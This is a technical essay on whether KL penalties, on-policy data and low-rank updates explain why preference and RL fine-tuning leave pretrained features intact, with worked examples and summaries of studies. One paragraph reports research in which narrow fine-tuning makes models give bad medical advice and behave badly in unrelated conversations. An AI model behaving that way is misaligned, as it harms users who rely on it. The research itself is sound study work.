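The gain $g$ sets how strongly the feature promotes the word and starts at 1. The offset $s$ starts at 0 and acts only on prompts about quarrels. At the start $z=2$, so "pig" has probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$ in both contexts.

Training can lower the logit to −2 in quarrels, and the probability to 0.12, by setting either $g=0$ or $s=4$. The first counts as erasure because $g$ stands for all the weights that hold the feature, such as its key and value vectors. (If $g$ were really a single number, anyone could set it back.) On each prompt where the probability changes, the KL divergence from the reference is

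$$0.12\log\frac{0.12}{0.88}+0.88\log\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx1.52\text{ nats}.$$

If half the prompts that the penalty covers are about quarrels and half are about farms, the costs are:

| Change | "pig" in quarrels | "pig" on farms | KL, quarrels | KL, farms | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure ($g=0$) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Offset ($s=4$) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.76 |

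The offset incurs half the KL penalty that erasure does. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and avoiding "pig" in a quarrel earns 0.4 units of reward, while the reward ignores word choice on farm prompts. By the closed-form solution, the best shift in quarrels is $0.4/0.1=4$, which both changes provide. Both also raise the average reward over all prompts by 0.15. The penalty is 0.08 for the offset and 0.15 for erasure, so a model that erased the feature would score no better than one that hadn't changed.

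If the penalty covers only prompts about quarrels, the offset has no advantage over erasure, because both give a KL divergence of 1.52 nats. So does any mixture with the same effect on quarrels, such as $g=0.5$ with $s=2$. But if even a small share of the prompts are about farms, the optimum is $g=1$, because $s$ alone can lower the logit in quarrels, and changing $g$ would add divergence on farms. That holds for any positive $\beta$, which affects only the best size of $s$.

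The reward could also preserve the feature. If a reward model gave higher scores to farm stories that use "pig" where it fits, erasing the feature would lower the reward even without a KL penalty. In both cases, the feature remains because training includes prompts that require it.

GPT-2's training against toxic text was probably closer to the case where offset and erasure tie. Its prompts were Wikipedia sentences, and few ordinary continuations of such sentences depend on a vector that promotes swear words. The DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, so it may have penalized erasing that vector only slightly.

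### Which weight changes cost the most

For a network with millions of weights, nobody can list every route as above, but a standard approximation gives the cost of any small change. If training changes the weights by a vector $\Delta$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta.$$

*FAdam* (2024) outlines the proof, which expands the divergence as a Taylor series around $\Delta=0$. The constant term is zero because the two models are identical there, and the linear term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum, so the quadratic term is left.

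The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over the prompts and the model's own answers. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) interprets this entry as a measure of how important the weight is to the model's predictions. Off-diagonal entries show how changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

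In the "pig" example, the Fisher information of the logit is $0.88\times0.12$, about 0.105. One unit of $g$ moves the logit by 4 in both contexts, so the Fisher information of $g$ is $16\times0.105=1.68$. One unit of $s$ moves the logit by 1, and only in quarrels, so its Fisher information averages about 0.052. For the same small step, changing $g$ therefore adds 32 times as much KL penalty as changing $s$. But $s$ has to move four times as far to have the same effect in quarrels, which multiplies its penalty by 16 because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The offset's penalty is therefore half as large as that of changing $g$, as in the exact calculation.

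The approximation gets this ratio right, but its penalties, 0.84 for erasure and 0.42 for the offset, are far below the exact values of 1.52 and 0.76. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) derives the formula for changes approaching zero, so a logit shift of 4 is too large for it.

The KL penalty rises fastest along directions in weight space that strongly change the model's probabilities on many of the prompts it covers. Changing weights that most sentences rely on therefore tends to incur a large penalty. Moving the weights along a direction that affects none of those probabilities adds no penalty, however far they move. For example, if a language learned in pretraining never appears in the preference prompts, the penalty would not directly protect the features specific to that language.

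A limit on the KL divergence therefore limits the change in the weights only under an extra condition. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, state it for a single small update, with the current model as the starting point. Suppose the update changes the outputs by at most $K$ nats, and the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction in which the weights move. Then the length of the update is at most about

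$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

With $K=0.01$ and $\mu=1$, the weights can move by at most 0.14. With $\mu=0.0001$, the limit is 14. By this bound, the KL term discourages moving a weight only to the extent that the move changes the outputs, whereas the conjecture about GPT-2 assumes that it discourages each weight from moving far. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarizes Zhu and colleagues as arguing that the KL constraint limits an update's size but not its location, which they attribute to the structure of the pretrained weights.

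### Gradient descent without the penalty

Now we drop the KL penalty and train only on quarrels, using plain gradient descent to lower the logit. We assume that raising parameter $\theta_i$ by 1 changes the logit by a fixed amount $a_i$. As with GPT-2's value vectors, gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to $a_i$, so the parameter's contribution to the change in the logit is proportional to $a_i^2$.

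The gain has an effect of 4 and the offset an effect of −1. Their contributions are in the ratio 16 to 1, so the gain accounts for 94% of the change in the logit. When the logit reaches −2, $g$ has dropped from 1 to 0.06 and $s$ has risen to only 0.24. Gradient descent has nearly erased the feature, and the probability of "pig" on farm prompts has dropped from 0.88 to 0.15, even though no training prompt mentioned a farm.

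A real network has many weights that could contribute to an offset. The table shows what happens when more offset parameters, each with an effect of −1 in quarrels and none on farms, share the work:

| Offset parameters | Gain's share of the shift | Final gain | Change in each offset parameter | "pig" on farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
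| 100 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.87 |

With 1,000 offset parameters, the feature stays almost unchanged even without a KL penalty. Each parameter moves by only 0.004, but together they lower the logit by nearly 4. The bottom row resembles the offset in GPT-2, which combines small contributions from thousands of neurons.

This follows from a known property of gradient descent. When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, gradient descent on a linear model finds the one closest to the starting weights. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains why for linear regression. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights move only in directions spanned by those inputs. In the example with one offset parameter, pure erasure moves the weights a distance of 1, and a pure offset moves them a distance of 4. Gradient descent finds the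 closest solution, a mixture of the two at a distance of 0.97. With 1,000 offset parameters, the distance for a pure offset falls to 0.13, because each parameter moves only slightly and distance depends on the sum of the squared moves.

Gradient descent thus keeps the weights close to where they started, while the KL penalty keeps the outputs close to the reference model's. With one offset parameter and the penalty applied to some farm prompts, these preferences conflict. The penalty doesn't affect the first update, because its gradient is zero while the trained model matches the reference. It can raise $g$ again only after $g$ has fallen and changed the outputs on farm prompts. If training stops early, much of the damage may remain, though there is little damage with 1,000 offset parameters.

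The result doesn't depend on using plain gradient descent. In the simplest case, RMSprop, the optimizer in the original GPT-2 run, would move every parameter by the same amount regardless of its effect on the output. The gain would then produce 80% of the change in the output with one offset parameter and 0.4% with 1,000.

### How far the calculation carries over

A transformer is not linear in its weights, because the logit depends on products of weights from different layers and each weight's effect changes as the others change. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a linearized network finds the solution closest to the starting point, and shows that very wide two-layer networks behave similarly because their weights stay near their initial values. The small weight changes in GPT-2 make a linear approximation plausible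 there but don't prove that it holds. Nonlinearity could also help preserve a feature, since a ReLU neuron that an offset has turned off on some token gets no gradient from that token.

The example also assumes the size of each parameter's effect. The outcome depends on the sum of the squared effects, not only on the number of offset parameters. If each of the 1,000 offset parameters had an effect of 0.1 rather than 1, their squares would add up to 10, compared with 16 for the gain. The change in the gain would then account for 62% of the change in the output, and $g$ would fall to 0.38. In a real network, many weights hold the feature as well, and their squared effects add up in the same way. Predicting the outcome would therefore require measuring both sums on the actual model and training data.

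The most important assumption is that the offset acts only in quarrels. If $s$ lowered the logit on every prompt, it would incur the same KL penalty as erasure, 1.52 nats in both contexts. Gradient descent with 1,000 such parameters would still leave $g$ near 1, so the feature would remain in the weights, but the model would stop using "pig" in farm stories.

A real network has to build this selectivity from its own activations, where features can interfere with each other. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from the common hypothesis that language models represent far more features than their residual streams have dimensions. If so, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and an offset meant for one feature also shifts the input to others. In the paper's theory, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes this interference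 worse.

Some evidence suggests that training doesn't produce a context-specific change by default. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers often start to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed added a KL penalty to preserve the model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not behave badly when asked general questions about other subjects. This is similar to adding farm prompts to the penalty, although the training here added a bad behaviour instead of suppressing one, and the result is about outputs, not whether a feature survived. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper on the same work, reports that the general change is "more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. In these experiments, the KL penalty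 mainly kept the change within its intended context.

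## The same kind of training with the KL penalty removed

If the KL penalty protects pretrained features, removing it should damage them more. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, developers can remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. When they train on preference pairs, they can choose a loss without a reference model. Several research groups have tried one or both, but most measured weights or test scores and didn't look for particular features.

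### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared each of ten publicly released models with its version from before RL or preference training. They measured *update sparsity*, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training, stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16, differed by at most 0.00001.

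The models came from seven training algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are on-policy RL methods. GRPO, which most of the experiments below use, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answers, and ORPO and SimPO don't use a reference model.

| Algorithm | Model | On-policy | KL or reference term | Weights unchanged |
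|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | no | yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | no | yes | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | no | yes | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama-3 8B | no | yes | 81.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | yes | yes | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | yes | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | yes | 86.0% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | yes | no | 77.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | no | no | 76.9% |
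| SimPO | Llama-3 8B | no | no | 86.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed far more of the weights, leaving only 6% to 15% as they were. The three models trained without a KL or reference term fall in the middle of the range for the others. The paper's appendix adds a second ORPO model with 53% of its weights unchanged, which is below the 68.5% minimum in the main text but still far above the SFT figures.

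These models differ in many ways besides the KL term, so Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a direct comparison. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, once with the KL penalty and once without. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They give a single figure for each setting, so the one-point gap could easily be noise.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates to training on text close to what the model would already write, because the model needs to change little to fit it. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers with the ordinary SFT loss, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. In two models trained with DPO on answers unlike their own, only 6.8% and 7.7% of the weights stayed the same, although the DPO loss includes a reference model. A reference term therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient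 for sparse updates. These comparisons are not fully controlled, since some of the models came from public releases with different training settings.

They also followed one PRIME run over time. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their original values, and 20% ended up different. Rerunning the training while updating only the weights that had changed produced a model at least as accurate as the original, with 90.5% of its weights matching (94.0% in a similar test with DPO). Which weights change is partly predictable, since two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

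The updates were sparse but nearly full-rank. *Update rank* is the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix, and it averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked. A sparse matrix can have full rank, as does the 4,096-by-4,096 identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and is 99.98% zeros. But rank counts a direction however little the weights moved along it, so these figures don't show whether a few directions account for most of the change.

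### What unchanged weights imply about erasure

Even a very sparse update could erase a pretrained feature. In GPT-2 medium, the key and value vectors of one neuron make up 2,048 of about 355 million weights, or 0.0006%. Training could overwrite both vectors and still leave more than 99.99% of the model's weights unchanged.

Sparsity also doesn't mean that training avoids most features. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar share of weights changes in nearly every matrix, apart from the small normalization layers. If the changes are also spread evenly within a matrix, then at 81.4% sparsity about 760 of the 4,096 numbers in a typical key vector of Tülu 3 8B have changed. The effect on the feature depends on how far those numbers moved, which a count of changed weights doesn't measure.

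Much of the sparsity may come from rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, saw sparse updates in their own RL runs and traced them to bfloat16. For weights near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00003 is lost in rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity was gone. The measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance. For the KTO model at the top of the range in the table, it drops from 96.0% to 71.8% when Mukherjee and colleagues tighten the tolerance to 0.00000001.

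"Unchanged" therefore often means "changed by less than the format can record". Even so, many weights moved very little in these runs, and in the direct comparison this was about as true without a KL penalty as with one. The comparison does not support the conjecture about GPT-2 that the penalty discourages each weight from moving far.

### On-policy training stays close on its own

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained some models by RL, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and others by SFT on the same prompts, with answers mostly from stronger models. They tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, knowledge, instruction following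 and coding.

Across dozens of runs with different settings, the RL models improved at the new task and kept nearly all of their performance on the old ones. The SFT models could match them on the new task only by getting worse at old ones, most sharply in mathematics. The RL runs preserved the most without a KL penalty, which is a problem for any account that treats the penalty as essential.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, which meant that many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

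The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. The usual penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which explained 93% in the classifier. Measures of how far weights or activations had moved explained only 34% to 58%. Some runs changed the weights a lot without causing forgetting, and others caused it with small changes. Small weight changes like those in GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a model has kept what it learned.

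Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the least divergence from the original model. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. So forgetting seems to depend on how far the final output distribution is from the original one, rather than on RL itself.

They next asked why RL ends up closer. On the chemistry task they compared four losses: GRPO, a simpler on-policy method that trains only on correct answers, SFT, and SimPO with incorrect answers from another model. The two on-policy methods both produced small divergence and little forgetting, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The SimPO result matters for preference training because SimPO, much like DPO, trains on bad answers as well as good ones, and the model still forgot when the answers weren't its own.

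#### Why rewards of 0 and 1 favour nearby solutions

The theory behind this result splits on-policy training into two repeated steps. The first keeps only the correct answers from the model's current distribution, in their existing proportions. The second moves the model towards that filtered distribution. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the current model.

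For example, suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly with wording A 30% of the time, and correctly with wording B 10% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves A at 75% and B at 25%, a distribution that is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, from the original. SFT on a dataset that always uses wording B produces an equally accurate model that is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, from the original.

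Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the two steps converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting point, given two assumptions. The proof assumes that each round fits the filtered distribution almost exactly, and that the set of distributions the model can represent has a convenient geometry. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second assumption, so the theorem is best read as explaining why training tends toward that closest model.

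The theory also connects with the closed-form solution for penalized training, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $r$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer gets the same factor, so the correct answers keep their proportions. As $\beta$ shrinks, the share of wrong answers goes to zero and the solution approaches the filtered distribution. By this theory, on-policy training with no penalty reaches nearly the same distribution as training with a very weak penalty.

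*RL's Razor* supports the idea that a model keeps more of its old abilities when its outputs stay near the original's. But in these experiments the outputs stayed close because of the data, without a penalty. The results are mostly test scores. The closest the paper comes to measuring features is comparing each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original's. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

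### Switching the penalty on and off

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty directly. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the tasks they hadn't trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests.

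GRPO with its usual KL penalty ($\beta=0.05$) caused little forgetting. Training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge with GRPO raised its score there by 14.6 points without lowering its scores elsewhere, while SFT on answers from a larger model raised it by 11.1 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 38.5. Removing the penalty ($\beta=0$) left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same in every combination of model family and task except Llama on instruction following.

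Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is responsible for the difference. In their tests, SFT on correct answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting.

That result complicates Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation for sparse updates. In their experiment, SFT on a model's own answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, but in Chen and colleagues' runs, SFT on a model's own earlier answers still did a lot of harm. The models and learning rates differ, but together the results are another reason not to treat sparsity as a measure of what survives. When GPT-2 was trained against toxic text, the preferred continuations came from GPT-2 before training, so they were close to the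 policy at the start but not on-policy. Given Chen and colleagues' result, that closeness alone may not explain why so much survived.

Chen and colleagues also question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their runs, the correlation between the two was 0.52, and in some comparisons the run with the smaller divergence forgot more. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger drop on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, which may explain part of the disagreement with *RL's Razor*.

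A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that on-policy data prevents forgetting only up to a point. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. On-policy training moved the new-task peak to its target and left the old peak nearly intact, whereas the equivalent of SFT took probability away from the old peak. When they put the target further away, on-policy training began to cause forgetting too.

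### What survives inside the network

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then, starting from the SFT model, with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. In each model, they searched for a *circuit*, a subset of attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) that carries the information needed to answer chemistry questions.

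The original model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit included about 52% of those heads, and the RL model's included about 68%. In separate measurements taken during training, the shares were 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL. So the RL model, which was trained without a KL penalty, kept more of the original circuit than the SFT model did, in line with the results on forgetting.

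The margin over chance is small, though. A random set of about 265 heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include 46% of the original heads, and a random set the size of the RL model's circuit would include 51%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also don't report how closely two searches of the same model would agree, so part of the apparent loss could come from the search itself. And the circuit handles the task the models were being trained on, so it is a poor stand-in for a feature that preference training is meant to suppress.

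The RL model started from the SFT model but ended up sharing more heads with the original than the SFT model did. If the search is reliable, some heads that SFT had dropped from the circuit came back into use, so SFT had not destroyed them. The RL model's outputs were also further from the original's, in KL divergence, than the SFT model's were. That conflicts with the idea that closeness in outputs is what preserves a model's internal machinery. It doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured the divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones.

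In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem studied what training adds by teaching three pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests. They used plain SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written-out reasoning, or ORPO, then traced which components produce the refusals. In all three models, the activation direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was more similar between plain SFT and ORPO than between either of them and SFT with reasoning. In Llama, attention heads contributed most to the refusals after plain SFT, while MLP layers contributed most after ORPO.

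None of the three methods includes a KL penalty, so the study doesn't test how a penalty affects refusal. It does show that without one, the internal location of a learned behaviour can vary a good deal between methods. Part of the variation may come from the data, since SFT used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used 11,179.

### Does the reference model restrain DPO at all?

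DPO, the method in the GPT-2 experiment, raises another problem for the first claim. The reference model's probabilities are constants in the DPO loss. They affect how much weight each pair gets, but the gradient on any one pair always pushes towards a larger margin, so it never pulls the model back.

Whether training has a natural stopping point depends on the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals this gap divided by $\beta$. As $p$ approaches 1, the gap grows without limit. DPO therefore overfits the data and ignores the KL term when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, as Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes.

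Azar and colleagues proposed another loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) writes the loss on a pair as the squared difference between the margin and $1/(2\beta)$. If people disagree about the pair, the margin that minimizes the average loss over their verdicts is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$.

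| Share preferring the first answer | Best margin, DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Best margin, DPO, $\beta=1$ | Best margin, IPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 |

In the first two rows, $\beta$ works as a penalty weight should, and a tenfold increase cuts the best margin to a tenth. In the last row, $\beta$ has no effect on the margin DPO moves towards. The last row is the common case, because a preference dataset usually records a single verdict for each pair. It also describes the GPT-2 experiment, where the continuation steered towards toxicity always lost. Here, how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and when training is stopped.

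This effect can be weaker in real training because a network uses the same weights for every pair, so conflicting verdicts on similar pairs limit each other's influence. In the classic recipe, a separate reward model has a similar effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates Azar and colleagues' view that dropping this model removes an important source of regularization, which lets DPO drift towards always giving the same answer.

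Small experiments support this. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, mentions a test on a synthetic decision problem where DPO was prone to overfitting that IPO could avoid. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) varied $\beta$ when training language models on number puzzles. DPO needed a fairly large $\beta$ to train stably and limit overfitting, while IPO's results hardly depended on $\beta$. So $\beta$ does affect DPO in a finite run.

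IPO doesn't fully restore the constraint either. *Preference as Reward* argues that both losses control only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities can still move far from the reference together, and so can the probabilities of answers that appear in no pair.

### Where an explicit penalty could still matter

All this is evidence against the KL penalty being the general reason that features survive. The penalty may still help in some cases, and the experiments that remove it are less demanding tests than they may seem.

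The Shenfeld, Chen and Rojas Nunez papers all used rewards of 0 or 1. With such rewards, a small penalty barely changes the optimal model. For the model that is right 40% of the time, at $\beta=0.05$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the optimal chance of a wrong answer is about 3 in a billion, and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Removing the penalty therefore changes almost nothing, if on-policy training does favour nearby solutions.

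The penalty matters much more when the scores are graded, as they usually are in preference training. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. With no penalty, it always gives the first. The theorem in *RL's Razor* doesn't cover graded scores, and without the penalty, training can keep pushing the model away from where it started to gain reward from ever smaller differences in score.

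The penalty may also matter in long runs, because it starts to have an effect only once the outputs have drifted. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' models seem to fit this, but they can't settle the question because the models, data and learning rates all differ. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with a penalty for more than 8,000 steps and kept 86% of its weights unchanged, whereas Eurus-2 trained without one for less than a twentieth as long and kept 77%. The Llama models trained on instruction following are better evidence, because removing the penalty did change their balance between learning and forgetting, but they are one exception among otherwise similar results.

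The penalty could also matter when the training answers come from older versions of the model or from other models, since there is then no on-policy data to keep the divergence low. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study RL on such answers. If their link between divergence and forgetting is causal, any penalty that really lowers the divergence should reduce forgetting in these runs. DPO's reference term evidently isn't strong enough, given the two models that kept only 7% or 8% of their weights unchanged. An explicit penalty on ordinary prompts would be different from that term, and in the experiments with bad medical advice, it confined the advice to medical questions.

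The form of the penalty may contribute to overoptimization. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, replacing the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence makes DPO provably robust to overoptimization, which standard DPO is not. The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the ratio of the two models' probabilities, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely therefore counts as 100 in the average each time the model gives it, compared with 4.6 under KL.

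None of these studies varies $\beta$ and then checks whether a particular pretrained feature is still in the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues removed the penalty and counted how many weights changed, Chen and colleagues removed it and measured accuracy, and *(N,K)-Puzzle* varied it and measured accuracy. Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked inside the network but had no penalized run for comparison. The GPT-2 toxicity experiment would be a good setting for this test, because the toxic vectors are already known and Yang and colleagues gave the penalty a separate coefficient. One could train at several values of that coefficient, including zero, stop each run when toxicity has fallen by the same amount, and compare what is left of those vectors.

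## How small an update can be, and where it lands

Removing the KL penalty seldom made models change more weights or forget more, so something else must usually keep the changes small. One simple explanation is the second claim, that a small or low-rank update is enough to change a model's outputs, so training doesn't need to rewrite features. Counting the weights that changed in an ordinary run can't test this, because some of those changes may have had no effect. A more direct test is to limit the update in advance and see whether the model still learns.

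### Low-rank adapters

Engineers often limit updates with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA.$$

If $W$ maps a vector of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers to one of $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers, then $A$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix, where $r$ is the rank. The scale $\gamma$ is fixed. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which hold $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's outputs are initially unchanged.

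In GPT-2 medium, the value vectors of one MLP layer form a matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 4,194,304 weights. A rank-1 adapter for this matrix has 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 trainable numbers, about 0.12% of that total. A rank-16 adapter has 81,920, about 2%.

With rank 1, $B$ is a single column $\mathbf{b}$ and $A$ is a single row $\mathbf{a}^{\top}$. For an input $\mathbf{h}$, the adapted matrix gives

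$$W'\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{h}+\gamma(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{b}.$$

A rank-1 update $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^\top$ to a matrix that writes into the residual stream adds a multiple of the fixed vector $\mathbf{b}$ to what the layer wrote before. The size of this offset depends on the input, and it is zero for any input orthogonal to $\mathbf{a}$.

A rank-1 update can also erase a feature. Each column of $W$ is one value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and $\mathbf{h}$ contains the coefficients $m_i$. If $\gamma=1$, $\mathbf{b}=-\mathbf{v}_i$, and $\mathbf{a}$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the output becomes $W\mathbf{h}-m_i\mathbf{v}_i$, so the update has deleted $\mathbf{v}_i$ from the weights. A second rank-1 update could delete its key. A low-rank update can add an offset, but low rank alone doesn't prevent it from erasing an individual feature.

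### From three million parameters to thirteen

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight. In the RL experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded for correct answers to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), with no KL term in the objective. At each method's best learning rate, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. The rank-1 adapters contain about 3 million numbers in total, 0.04% as many as the model's 8 billion weights.

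Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information this kind of RL provides. Each answer gets one score, which gives the model about one bit of information on what the reward favours. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it provided about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapters' 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer carries information, and low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset became too large for them.

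Performance also depended on which layers had adapters. Adapters on the MLP layers alone did about as well as adapters on every layer. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with slightly more trainable parameters (0.25 billion, against 0.24 billion for the MLP layers). This may be because, early in fine-tuning, each layer's influence depends on a sum over its weights' gradients, so the largest layers usually have the most influence. The same kind of sum determined how far the gain moved in the worked "pig" example.

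Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, begins with a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and gives each a size, its singular value. TinyLoRA keeps only the two largest pieces and lets training recombine them:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

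$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two pieces, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$. A few trained numbers can therefore change a large share of the model's weights.

Morris and colleagues trained 13 such numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO without a KL penalty. This raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95% and recovered about 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

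Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, or 90,000 scored answers. At one bit per answer, that gives 90,000 bits, a very generous upper limit on what the model had to store.

This setup also makes erasure nearly impossible under the definition used here. If a feature stopped activating, someone who knew the fixed matrices could restore it by resetting 13 numbers.

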